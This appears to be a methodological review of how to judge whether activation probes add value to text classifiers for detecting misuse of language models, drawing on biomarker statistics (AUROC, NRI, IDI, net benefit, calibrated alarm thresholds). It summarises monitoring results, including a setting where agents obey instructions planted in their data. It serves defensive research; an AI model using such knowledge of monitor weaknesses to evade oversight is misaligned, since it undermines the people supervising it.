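A marker can significantly improve a model's likelihood while barely raising its AUROC. *Association of D-dimer levels with vascular calcification in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether D-dimer helps to identify calcified arteries in 346 dialysis patients. Adding it to eleven other predictors improved the likelihood (P = 0.002), but the AUROC rose only from 0.787 to 0.802 (P = 0.074). *Benchmarking inflammation-nutrition and TyG-related indices for 5-year mortality risk in adults* reports the same pattern for all three additions to a model of death among people with sleep apnoea. Each had a likelihood-ratio P value below 0.001, but the AUROC gains, between 0.008 and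 0.018, were not significant.

A new biomarker may barely raise the AUROC, partly because a strong baseline leaves few errors to correct. For example, adding a score with an AUROC of 0.65 on its own would raise a baseline of 0.70 to 0.74, but a baseline of 0.95 only to 0.954. This assumes that the two scores are independent among the cases and among the non-cases, and that they follow bell curves of equal width. The new score shifts the odds of disease just as much in both situations. *Serial plasma proenkephalin A 119–159 and dipeptidyl peptidase 3 after cardiac arrest* found that one of the blood markers improved the likelihood but not the AUROC, which was already 0.89 to 0.90 with the established predictors.

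A baseline can also score high because the test cases are too easy. In *Serum Endothelin-1 in Suspected Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, a study of clots in the lungs, the baseline combined D-dimer with a checklist of symptoms and medical history. It reached an AUROC of 0.966, and the new marker added nothing detectable. The paper treats this result as inconclusive because the selection of patients had probably made the cases unusually easy to tell from the non-cases. Test sets for misuse detectors can have the same defect if the harmful prompts are obviously harmful and the harmless ones contain nothing suspicious. If a text classifier scores 0.99 on such a set, a small ΔAUROC is weak evidence against the probe.

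DeLong's test is the usual significance test for ΔAUROC, but its use with nested models is disputed. The test assumes that the estimated difference would follow a bell curve over many repeated studies. Demler and colleagues found that it does not when the added marker is useless. β₂ is then close to zero and the two models rank the patients almost identically, so the differences bunch near zero with a long tail to the right. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (Enserro and Miller, 2025) found in simulations that confidence intervals based on the bell curve are appropriate only when the marker has a strong effect. It recommends bootstrap intervals instead. To compute one, a researcher redraws the patients at random with replacement many times, recalculates the difference each time, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of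 the results.

The reply *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* defends DeLong's test as valid even for nested models, provided that researchers train both models, fix them, and then score an independent sample. If this is right, the fault lies in testing models on the data used to train them. Researchers who study misuse detectors usually have a separate test set, so they can easily meet this condition.

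### Calibration

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if a model halved every risk it predicted. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies, which McKenzie and colleagues found to be imperfect in their probes. Researchers often check it by fitting a line to new data:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b · log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's prediction and q is the probability that fits the observed outcomes. Perfect calibration means a is 0 and b is 1. A slope b below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which overfitting commonly causes. Zhang and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.84 for their model with D-dimer. They also reported the Brier score, the average of (p − y)². It reflects both calibration and ranking, and lower is better. Adding D-dimer improved it only from 0.179 to 0.176.

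Poor calibration can harm patients. Everett, Brown and colleagues describe a trial of about 1,200 people with chest pain in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018* (2018), a collection of conference abstracts. In one group, doctors followed a guideline and sent anyone with a calculated risk above 60% straight to invasive angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that requires inserting a tube into them. Only 28% of those angiograms showed disease, because the model overestimated risk. In this group, 28.8% of patients had an unnecessary angiogram, compared with 7.5% and 7.1% in two groups where patients had a scan first.

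The AUROC does not detect such errors. In *BIMS-GA*, a study of a biomarker panel for diagnosing pancreatic cancer, five classifiers had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, but two produced untrustworthy probabilities.

Misuse detectors are especially likely to overestimate the probability of misuse, because researchers often train them on sets in which half the requests are misuse. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on such a set and gives a request a score of 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is misuse, the odds shrink by a factor of 9,999, to about 0.1, and the probability of misuse is about 9%. Subtracting a constant from α corrects this, as long as harmful and harmless requests otherwise look as they did in training. The correction doesn't change the AUROC.

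### Net reclassification improvement

Many researchers were unhappy that markers with strong associations barely changed the AUROC. In 2008 Pencina and colleagues proposed two measures that look at how the predictions for individual patients change. For the net reclassification improvement (NRI), a researcher sorts patients into risk categories under each model and counts those who move:

NRI = [P(up | case) − P(down | case)] + [P(down | non-case) − P(up | non-case)]

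A misuse detector has two categories, flagged and not flagged. The net share of misuse that moves up is then the rise in TPR, and the net share of harmless requests that moves down is the fall in FPR, so the formula becomes:

NRI = ΔTPR − ΔFPR

Take the service with 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse. Suppose that adding a probe to its text classifier raises the TPR from 70% to 80% and the FPR from 0.1% to 1%. The NRI is 0.10 − 0.009 = +0.091, which looks like a clear success. The counts look very different:

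| | Text classifier | With the probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 1,000 | about 10,000 | about +9,000 |
| Precision | 6.5% | 0.8% | −5.7 points |

Each additional catch comes with about 900 more false alarms. The NRI doesn't show this because it adds percentages of two groups of very different sizes. One percentage point is a single request in the misuse group but 9,999 requests in the harmless traffic. The NRI therefore gives one additional catch the same weight as 9,999 avoided false alarms, which few operators would accept.

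The ten catches may not be due to the probe. In the earlier example, lowering the text classifier's threshold raised its TPR to 85% at the same FPR of 1%. That change has an NRI of +0.141 without any new information, so the system with the probe is worse than the text classifier with a lower threshold.

Pepe and colleagues recommend reporting the figures for cases and non-cases separately. Chambless and colleagues multiply the two figures by weights, w and 1 − w, that reflect how harmful each kind of error is. To choose the weights, researchers have to state how many false alarms they would accept to catch one case, as they also do when using net benefit and decision curves.

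The NRI also depends on how many categories there are and where the boundaries lie, so Cook advises researchers to fix both in advance. When there is no obvious boundary, some researchers use the overall rate of the disease. In the Women's Health Study, where the average ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was about 3%, that boundary would label about 28% of the women high-risk, although the usual threshold for prescribing statins is 7.5%. Cook calculates that for a condition affecting one person in 2,000, using the overall rate implies that a miss is 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

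A later version, the category-free NRI, avoids boundaries by counting any rise or fall in predicted risk. A patient whose predicted risk rises from 1.00% to 1.01% counts as much as one whose risk rises from 1% to 90%. The result ranges from −2 to 2, so it is not a proportion of patients, though readers often mistake it for one.

### Integrated discrimination improvement

The other measure that Pencina and colleagues proposed, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), does take the size of each change into account. It compares average predictions:

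IDI = (mean p_joint − mean p_base, among cases) − (mean p_joint − mean p_base, among non-cases)

Ling and colleagues give an example using the same existing test as before, which has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%. The new test has a TPR of 80% and the same FPR. Adding it raises the average predicted probability among the sick from 0.56 to 0.72 and lowers it among the healthy from 0.19 to 0.12. The IDI is therefore 0.16 + 0.07 = 0.23 (they report 0.24 because they round slightly differently). Gains in practice are usually much smaller. Tripathy and Patel cite an IDI of about 0.01 for adding a measure of heart rhythm to an established risk score.

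Cook warns that the IDI varies with how common the disease is and that its values are hard to interpret. Both problems would be severe in misuse detection. When one request in 10,000 is harmful, a well-calibrated detector gives nearly every request a probability close to zero, so even a useful probe may barely change the average probabilities that the IDI compares.

### How a useless marker can score well

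The NRI and the IDI can give opposite impressions of the same marker. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Expression of nucleotide-binding oligomerization domain-like receptor protein 1*, measured this protein (NLRP1) in 245 heart attack patients, 59 of whom had a further serious event, such as another heart attack or a stroke, within six months. When they added NLRP1 to a model with three established blood markers, the IDI was 0.000 (P = 0.834) and the category-free NRI was 0.315 (P = 0.037). Their abstract mentions only the NRI. They interpret the NRI as showing that NLRP1 moved a considerable proportion of patients into more appropriate risk categories, but the category-free NRI doesn't sort patients into categories.

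The AUROCs in the paper don't establish whether adding NLRP1 to the other three markers improves prediction. Qian and colleagues compared the AUROC for all four markers together, 0.822, with the AUROC for each marker alone. They tested what NLRP1 adds to the other three only within subgroups of patients, where the change in AUROC ranged from −0.007 to 0.060. Three of the ten changes had P values below 0.05, and even for those the confidence intervals reached zero.

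NLRP1 was significantly associated with the outcome, with an odds ratio of 1.49 per standard deviation, and the NRI may have detected only this association. Cook reports a finding by Pencina and colleagues that the category-free NRI tracks the odds ratio and acts as a test of association, at least when the marker is normally distributed. Otherwise the NRI can be erratic, and NLRP1 levels were very unevenly distributed.

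A more serious objection is that both measures can reward a model that has no new information at all. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a true risk of 10%, the other half have a true risk of 30%, and the baseline predicts exactly that. A rival model sorts the patients into the same halves but exaggerates the difference, predicting 2% and 38%. Its average prediction, 20%, is still correct. The measures come out as follows:

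| Measure | Result for the exaggerating model |
|---|---|
| Change in AUROC | 0 |
| Category-free NRI | +0.625 |
| IDI | +0.05 |
| Brier score | worsens from 0.150 to 0.156 |

The rival model raised the predictions for everyone in the higher-risk half, which includes three quarters of the people who fall ill, so the NRI and the IDI indicate an improvement. The Brier score does not, because it is a proper score, as is log loss. Under a proper score, a model gets the best expected result by giving the true probabilities. Hilden and Gerds showed that the NRI and the IDI are not proper, and so can indicate an improvement from a marker that adds nothing. Kerr and colleagues found that the category-free NRI can be very large for an uninformative marker, and that the standard formula underestimates the IDI's margin of error. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* cites similar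 doubts about P values for the NRI, including a warning that even an NRI below 0.01 may be statistically significant.

Leening and colleagues replied that Hilden and Gerds's example does not apply to models fitted by maximum likelihood, the usual method, because the average prediction of such models equals the observed rate of disease. They agreed that researchers must calibrate their models before judging a marker. The exaggerating model shows that a correct average is not enough. Maximum likelihood would also remove its exaggeration, but only on the data used for the fit, and a misuse detector has to work on new requests. Log loss and the TPR at a fixed FPR serve the same purposes as the NRI and the IDI without this defect, so there is little reason to use either the NRI or the IDI for misuse detectors.

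### The choice of baseline model

A new marker can also appear useful because the baseline fits the data badly. Schuit, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, in another abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, measured how much D-dimer adds to an existing model that predicts deep vein clots. They prepared the baseline for a new set of patients in three ways: keeping the original weights and adjusting only the overall score, refitting every weight, or selecting the predictors afresh, with and without D-dimer among the candidates.

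| Baseline | Change in AUROC | Category-free NRI |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights kept | 0.085 | 0.64 |
| All weights refitted | 0.082 | 0.61 |
| Predictors selected afresh | 0.080 | 0.59 |

D-dimer seemed to add less when the baseline model suited the new patients better. The differences are small, and the confidence intervals for the change in AUROC range from about −0.01 to 0.18, so these results illustrate the effect but don't prove it. The effect is easy to explain, though, because a model built on other patients makes avoidable errors on these patients, and a new predictor fitted to them can correct some of those errors.

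The effect could be much larger in misuse detection. A researcher might add a probe, trained on the same kind of data as the test set, to a text classifier that someone else trained with a different definition of harm. Part of any gain would then come from the probe's training examples, unless the researcher retrained the text classifier on the same ones. An SAE probe and the raw-activation probe used as its baseline also need the same training examples and equally careful tuning.

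Keeping the original weights is still the right choice for some questions. For example, an operator who buys a text classifier and can't retrain it needs to know what a probe would add to the existing classifier. Schuit and colleagues ask only that researchers choose the approach that matches their question.

### Joint models for trained detectors

Statisticians developed these methods for regressions with perhaps a dozen predictors. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,585 learned parameters, and a fine-tuned text classifier may have billions. The likelihood-ratio test's threshold of 3.84 assumes that the joint model has one more fitted coefficient than the baseline, but the probe's score already depends on thousands of fitted coefficients. With 3,585 or fewer training prompts, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A joint model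 fitted to the same prompts would then rely entirely on the probe, and the test would give a tiny P value even if the probe did no better than chance on new prompts.

The remedy is to fit the joint model to scores for prompts that the detectors did not see in training. Machine-learning researchers call this stacking, and it works as follows:

1. Set aside a test set and leave it untouched until the last step.
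2. Divide the remaining prompts into, say, five groups, or folds, keeping near-duplicates in the same fold.
3. Train the text classifier and the probe on four folds and score the fifth. Repeat this until every prompt has an out-of-fold score from each detector.
4. Fit the joint model to both sets of out-of-fold scores, and the baseline model to the text classifier's scores alone.
5. Retrain both detectors on all the training prompts, then freeze them and the two models.
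6. Score the test set once and compare the joint model with the baseline model.

Fitting the baseline model in step 4 recalibrates the text classifier's scores, as fitting the joint model also does. Without this step, the probe could appear to improve prediction when the joint model had only corrected the classifier's miscalibration. A prompted language model isn't trained on these prompts, so it doesn't need the folds unless someone tuned its instructions on them. The joint model is hard to overfit because it has only three coefficients.

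The fall in log loss on the test set replaces the likelihood-ratio test. The rise in TPR at a fixed FPR replaces the NRI, and because both models have the same FPR, the extra detections don't bring extra false alarms. Bootstrap intervals, computed from the same resampled requests for both models, show how much of the differences could be due to chance.

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why conventional significance tests are unreliable when run on cross-validation results instead of a separate test set. These tests assume that the results for different folds are independent, but with five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their prompts. Zeng and colleagues built pairs of models with equal expected performance and compared them using tests that should have found a difference at most 5% of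 the time. With ten folds, the two most common tests found one about 19% of the time. When the researchers repeated the cross-validation 30 times, as many guides recommend for stability, the tests found one 77% of the time. DeLong's test gave similar rates on one of the datasets, 21% and 77%. Of the 210 biomedical studies whose methods the researchers could assess, 97% had used tests that don't account for this overlap.

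Paired tests remain valid on a test set that researchers use only once, but Zeng and colleagues advise against relying on a single split of a small dataset, because the result can depend heavily on which cases land in the test set. For cross-validation on a single dataset, they propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly divides the data into two halves with no cases in common and cross-validates within each half to estimate how strongly the results depend on each other. Each model then trains on less than half of the data, so they suggest the corrected resampled t-test when cases are scarce. That test works with ordinary cross-validation, but it assumes a fixed degree of dependence between folds instead of estimating it.

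The improvement from a new biomarker also depends on the model that combines the predictors. *Incremental value of renal, metabolic, and inflammatory markers* reports the effect of adding two kidney measurements to a core model of cardiovascular disease, using data on 37,482 people. With a penalised regression, AUROC rose by 0.0046 and log loss fell by 0.0027. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, AUROC rose by 0.0029 and log loss fell by 0.0018. This may be because the trees had already extracted more from the core predictors, as a stronger text classifier might from the text.

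## Does a better ranking of requests make a better alarm?

Adding a probe to a text classifier can raise the AUROC without improving any decisions. The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks requests, but an operator must choose a cut-off and act on every request above it, for example by sending it to an investigator or blocking the user. The value of a better ranking depends on how many more catches and false alarms it produces at that cut-off, and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. The examples below mostly compare a text classifier alone with the same classifier plus a raw-activation probe. The calculations would be the same for an SAE probe added to a raw-activation probe.

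### Net benefit

*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. For a misuse detector, the equivalent is p, the lowest probability of misuse at which the operator would accept an alarm. An operator who would flag a request with a 10% chance of being misuse, but not one with a 9% chance, has a p of about 10%.

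This choice reveals how the operator weighs the two errors. Suppose that catching a case of misuse is worth B and a false alarm costs C. As Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) explain in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the expected gain and the expected loss are equal at p:

p × B = (1 − p) × C, so C / B = p / (1 − p)

At a p of 10%, a false alarm costs one ninth of what a catch is worth. At a p of 1%, it costs one ninety-ninth. Net benefit uses this ratio to express false alarms in the same unit as catches:

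net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × p / (1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n requests. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero. A net benefit of 60 per million requests is worth as much as catching 60 cases per million with no false alarms.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through an invented example of 100 men with a suspicious blood test, 25 of whom have aggressive prostate cancer. Doctors normally biopsy all of them, which finds the 25 cancers but means 75 unnecessary biopsies. If doctors used a new marker to choose whom to biopsy, they would biopsy only 72 men and find 22 of the cancers, with 50 unnecessary biopsies. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a p of 10%. The net benefit per 100 men is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for biopsying everyone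 and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for using the marker, so this urologist should ignore the marker. At a p of 20%, using the marker has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.3. The marker's TPR of 88% and FPR of 67% are the same in both cases, so a doctor cannot decide whether to use it from those two figures alone.

### Extra catches and extra false alarms

In the earlier example, the service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse. Its text classifier catches 70 of them at an FPR of 0.1%, with about 1,000 false alarms. If adding a probe raises the TPR to 80% and leaves the FPR unchanged, the system catches 10 more misuse requests with the same number of false alarms. This adds 10 to the net benefit per million requests at any p.

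Even with that gain, neither detector is necessarily worth using. A detector with a fixed cut-off beats flagging nothing only if its precision is higher than p, and precision here is 6.5% without the probe and 7.4% with it. At a p of 1%, the false alarms offset 10.1 catches, so the net benefit is 59.9 without the probe and 69.9 with it. At a p of 10%, they offset 111 catches, so both detectors have a negative net benefit and the operator would do better to flag nothing.

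In the earlier example with an NRI of +0.091, the probe raised the TPR to 80% but also raised the FPR from 0.1% to 1%. At a p of 1%, the 9,999 false alarms cost as much as 101 catches, so the net benefit falls from 59.9 to −21.0, a change of about −81. The change would be an improvement only for an operator with a p below about 0.11%, and even that operator would do better to lower the text classifier's own cut-off, as the net benefits per million requests show:

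| Detector and cut-off | TPR | FPR | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, strict | 40% | 0.01% | 39.9 | 39.0 | 28.9 |
| Text classifier, usual | 70% | 0.1% | 69.0 | 59.9 | −41.1 |
| Text classifier, lenient | 85% | 1% | 75.0 | −16.0 | −1,026 |
| With probe, same FPR | 80% | 0.1% | 79.0 | 69.9 | −31.1 |
| With probe, higher FPR | 80% | 1% | 70.0 | −21.0 | −1,031 |

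### Decision curves

Each row of the table keeps its cut-off fixed while p changes. A standard decision curve moves the cut-off as well. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, describe the steps, which for a misuse detector would be:

1. Choose a value of p.
2. Flag every request whose predicted probability of misuse is at least p.
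3. Count the true and false positives and calculate the net benefit.
4. Repeat for a range of values of p, and plot net benefit against p.
5. Do the same for the other detectors and for flagging everything.

An operator with a p of 10% would therefore use the text classifier's strict cut-off, which gives a net benefit of 28.9, instead of the usual one, which gives −41.1. If these three cut-offs were the only ones available, the text classifier's curve would pass through 75.0, 59.9 and 28.9. A fair comparison would choose the joint model's cut-off in the same way and use requests that were not in either detector's training data. A prompted model that answers only yes or no has no adjustable cut-off, so its net benefit can easily become negative as p rises.

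Rousson and Zumbrunn give a rule for locating the best cut-off on the ROC curve. It is the point where the slope of the curve equals

[(1 − π) / π] × [p / (1 − p)]

where π is again the share of requests that are misuse. With π at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1%, the slope is 101, so raising the FPR by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile only if it raises the TPR by more than 10.1 points. At a p of 10% the required slope is 1,111. An operator who detects rare misuse therefore works at the steep left-hand edge of the curve.

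The procedure finds the right cut-off only if the predicted probabilities are accurate. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a cancer model whose predictions are all divided by ten. A man with a 40% risk would be told his risk was 4% and would decline a biopsy. Misuse detectors trained on data in which half the examples are harmful overestimate the probability of harm, so without recalibration they would flag far too many requests.

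The share of misuse in the test set is also unsuitable for calculating net benefit when researchers have added extra harmful examples. Rousson and Zumbrunn recommend taking π from another source and using the two rates, which don't depend on it:

net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × p / (1 − p)

If π is unknown, researchers can repeat the calculation for several plausible values, and the result can change sign. If only 1 request in 100,000 is misuse, the text classifier catches 7 cases per million requests at its usual cut-off, and its net benefit at a p of 1% is −3.1. Adding the probe at the same FPR raises this to −2.1, which is still worse than flagging nothing.

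Choosing p is a judgement about consequences, so it can't come from the detector's results. The 2019 guide warns against the common mistake of finding the range where a model does well and recommending it for use there. In the 2016 paper, a urologist chooses a range of 5 to 20% after considering the risk of infection and what typical patients would accept. An operator might ask how many flagged conversations an investigator should be willing to open to find one real case. The answer could be 100 for a quick review, which makes p 1%, and two or three for closing an account. A detector may therefore be useful for choosing conversations to review but harmful as a trigger for bans. Kramár and colleagues make a related trade-off in the weighted error they use to compare detectors for Gemini.

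### The cost of running the detector

Net benefit as defined so far leaves out the cost of the detector. To include it, Vickers and colleagues ask how many people a doctor would test to find one case if the test were perfect. They subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit at every p. For a doctor who would order at most 30 scans to find one cancer, they subtract 1/30, or 0.033 per patient.

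Suppose an operator would run a perfect detector on at most a million requests to catch one case of misuse. The cost of running a detector on a million requests is then equivalent to one catch, so a probe that adds 10 catches per million requests has a net gain of 9. For an operator willing to run a perfect detector on only 50,000 requests per catch, the cost is equivalent to 20 catches, and the probe has a net loss of 10. The break-even point is 100,000 requests per catch. Most operators would probably accept far more requests per catch than that for a probe, because it costs so little to run, but a language-model judge with the same TPR and FPR might have a net loss if it doubled the cost of serving each request.

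The sources differ on how certain an operator should be before adopting a detector. The 2019 guide argues that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected value. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus that has been faster on average, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues accept that argument in general but see a role for confidence intervals when a mistake would replace an established practice with a worse one. An operator replacing a working text classifier with a probe faces that risk, and so has more reason to wait for stronger evidence than one adding a probe that can be switched off next week.

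### Monitors that cost more than doing nothing

*RESCUE* (2026) tested a related idea on monitors that warn when an AI-controlled robot is about to fail, so it provides no direct evidence about misuse or about how probes compare with text-based methods. It measured whether acting on the alarms led to a lower cost than never intervening. On its main tests, where the robots were already good at their tasks, none of the 15 comparisons showed a lower cost. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost on validation data, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on new data.

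A monitor met the weaker standard of doing better than random alarms raised at the same rate in five of the 15 comparisons. But a decoy that the researchers had built to work backwards also met this standard. Beating random alarms is a poor test for a misuse detector too, and the net benefit of flagging nothing is harder to beat when misuse is rare.

### Measuring the useful part of the ROC curve

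Researchers who don't know an operator's p still need to compare detectors. The usual AUROC is unsuitable because nearly all of it comes from FPRs that no operator would tolerate. Partial AUROC is the area over a chosen range of FPRs, from a to b:

partial AUROC = ∫ TPR(x) dx, for x from a to b

Dividing by b − a gives the average TPR over the range. The software package *pROC* also offers a version by McClish, which rescales the area so that a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5:

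standardised partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (area − area for guessing) / (area for perfection − area for guessing)]

Partial AUROC still gives most weight to the higher FPRs within its range. Between 0.1% and 10%, for example, the part above 1% takes up 91% of the width. The log-space AUROC that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used for requests about bioweapons corrects this. As a formula, it is

log-space AUROC = ½ × ∫ TPR(10^u) du, for u from −3 to −1

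The limits correspond to FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, and the factor of one half makes a perfect score equal 1. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (2025) uses the measure in a search for promising drug molecules. It traces the measure to a 2010 paper by Mysinger and Shoichet and calculates that random guessing scores about 0.0215. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the measure to compare probes for harmful intent.

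These measures can reverse the order of two detectors. In this invented example, each ROC curve is straight between the listed points when the FPR axis is logarithmic:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 85% | 65% |
| TPR at an FPR of 10% | 95% | 98% |
| AUROC | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Average TPR for FPRs from 0 to 10% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
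| Log-space AUROC | 0.838 | 0.645 |

Detector B has the higher AUROC, but at an FPR of 0.1% it catches 30 of the service's 100 misuse requests, while Detector A catches 70. The average TPR reflects part of this difference, and the log-space AUROC reflects much more of it.

Both measures have drawbacks. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power and can depend strongly on the chosen range. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of CT scan readings made with and without the patient's history. The difference was significant at an FPR of exactly 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%. *The partial area under the summary ROC curve* recommends the full AUROC on balance, partly because the partial area is more sensitive to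 differences between studies. That sensitivity matters when pooling medical studies, but it matters little when an operator compares two detectors on the same requests.

The log scale also involves a judgement about which errors matter. Half of the score still comes from FPRs between 1% and 10%, which would mean 10,000 to 100,000 false alarms per million requests, and FPRs below 0.1% don't count. Reporting the TPR at several fixed FPRs makes such choices easier to see. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this at 1%, 5% and 10%, because even a modest FPR can make a safeguard unusable when most prompts are harmless. All three FPRs are too high for a service that can tolerate only 0.1%.

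### When a score becomes an alarm

Researchers usually calculate log-space AUROC and the TPR at a fixed FPR from the ROC curve of the test set, where they can see which threshold gives each FPR. An operator has to set the threshold in advance, and it may give a different FPR on new traffic. Gao examined what happens when researchers also set the threshold in advance. The study added raw-activation probes to text baselines in four settings and graded the evidence on three levels.

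A detector reaches the lowest level, "representation accessibility", if a probe fixed during development ranks unseen cases well. To reach "restricted predictive value", it must also outperform a competitive text baseline that had the same information at the same moment, and the confidence interval for the improvement must exclude zero. The highest level, "alarm-policy validity", requires a threshold set on separate data, an FPR within the allowed limit when tested, a sufficient TPR, enough positive cases, and a statement of the consequences of errors and the resources the detector uses. None of these levels shows that acting on an alarm helps. Gao cites work in which interventions triggered by a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 could reduce agents' success.

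Researchers also have to define what counts as one alarm. A detector may score every turn of a conversation, but an investigator reviews the conversation as a whole, and one false alarm anywhere is enough to trigger that review. If each of n harmless turns has a false positive rate f and the errors are independent, then

FPR per conversation = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f at 5%, the FPR per conversation is 22.6% for five turns, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. It would be lower if false positives tended to occur in the same conversations, though never below 5%. It could also exceed the formula's result, reaching 50% for ten turns if no conversation had more than one false positive. The FPR per turn therefore doesn't determine the FPR per conversation. To keep the FPR per conversation at 0.1% over ten independent turns, an operator would need an FPR of about 0.01% per turn.

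*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) had already counted alarms per output, no matter how many steps the model took to write it. Gao extends the idea to agents, which may make several attempts at the same task. That study also shows how to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but keeping misses low made the false alarm rate high.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

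Gao sets each threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the true FPR is within a budget. The simplest case puts the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples. Imagine the score that a share α of all harmless requests exceed. The threshold ends up too low only if all m examples fall below that score, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. For this to be at most 5%, m must satisfy

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

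A budget of 10% needs at least 29 harmless examples, and one of 5% needs at least 59. The FPR of 0.1% in the running example needs at least 2,995, since log 0.05 / log 0.999 = 2,994.2. These are the minimums for setting a threshold at all. With only that many examples, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, which may be above the scores of most misuse.

More examples allow a lower threshold. With 372 examples and a 5% FPR budget, Gao could set the threshold at the twelfth-highest score. Flagging the top 5% of examples would have put it at roughly the eighteenth, but the true FPR could then easily have exceeded the budget by chance.

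The examples must be independent and come from the same kind of traffic as the requests the detector will screen. Ten turns of one conversation don't count as ten examples if the alarm is for the whole conversation. A large service can collect 2,995 conversations in moments, but it still has to check that they are harmless and that next month's traffic looks similar. Many academic test sets are too small to certify such a low false positive rate.

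### What happened in the four settings

None of Gao's settings is a direct test of misuse detection:

| Setting | What the detector predicts | Text baseline | Harmless calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether an input is high-stakes | words only | 69 |
| LASR | whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | words and three forecasts by a language model | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will obey an instruction planted in its data | words, task details and three forecasts | 100 |
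| ST-WebAgentBench | whether an agent will fail a task in a web application | words, task details and three forecasts | 23 |

The first setting uses the data of McKenzie and colleagues. The forecasts came from Qwen-14B, which read the same text as the protected model and predicted the outcome. Each joint model combined out-of-fold scores from the text baseline and the probe. Gao fixed all the thresholds before scoring the test sets, with these results:

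| Setting and detector | AUROC | TPR (FPR), 5% budget | TPR (FPR), 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, text | 0.940 | 37.8% (0.3%) | 66.6% (5.0%) |
| Models Under Pressure, probe | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| Models Under Pressure, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| LASR, text | 0.899 | 61.3% (4.7%) | 74.1% (11.8%) |
| LASR, probe | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
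| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5.3% (2.7%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
| AgentDojo, probe | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |

On Models Under Pressure, the joint model had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of the high-stakes inputs at the 5% budget. This is partly because the calibration set had only 69 harmless inputs, so the threshold had to be the highest harmless score, and the joint model used less than 1% of its 5% budget. A larger set might have allowed a lower threshold and a higher TPR.

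Adding the probe increased the TPR by 26.5 percentage points at the 5% budget (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7). The AUROC rose by less than 0.02, too little to suggest such a large gain. At the 10% budget the TPR gain was 7.6 points (−1.9 to 22.1), but the joint model also had fewer false alarms than the text baseline. The probe alone was not clearly better than the text baseline at either budget, so its contribution was visible only in the joint model.

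The gain at the 5% budget still might not benefit an operator. The joint model's FPR was 0.7% and the text baseline's was 0.3%, which appears to mean that the joint model raised two false alarms in about 300 harmless inputs and the text baseline raised one. If the same rates held in the service with 100 cases of misuse per million requests, the joint model would have a net benefit of about −3 at a p of 1%, and the text baseline about +4. One false alarm more or less would reverse that order, so a test of this size can't settle which detector is better for an operator who needs a very low FPR.

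LASR gives firmer evidence because it has more data and a stronger text baseline. The joint model increased the TPR by 10.6 points at the 5% budget (interval 7.5 to 13.9) and by 4.1 points at the 10% budget (interval 1.2 to 6.9). Its FPR was also lower than the baseline's at both budgets, so its net benefit would be higher at any p. The probe alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

Of the 969 requests in LASR's test set, 207 also appeared in its training set. On the other 762, the gains were 8.3 points at the 5% budget and 3.4 points at the 10% budget, and both intervals still excluded zero. The label here describes what the protected model will do next, so the gain could be smaller for a label that describes a user's intent.

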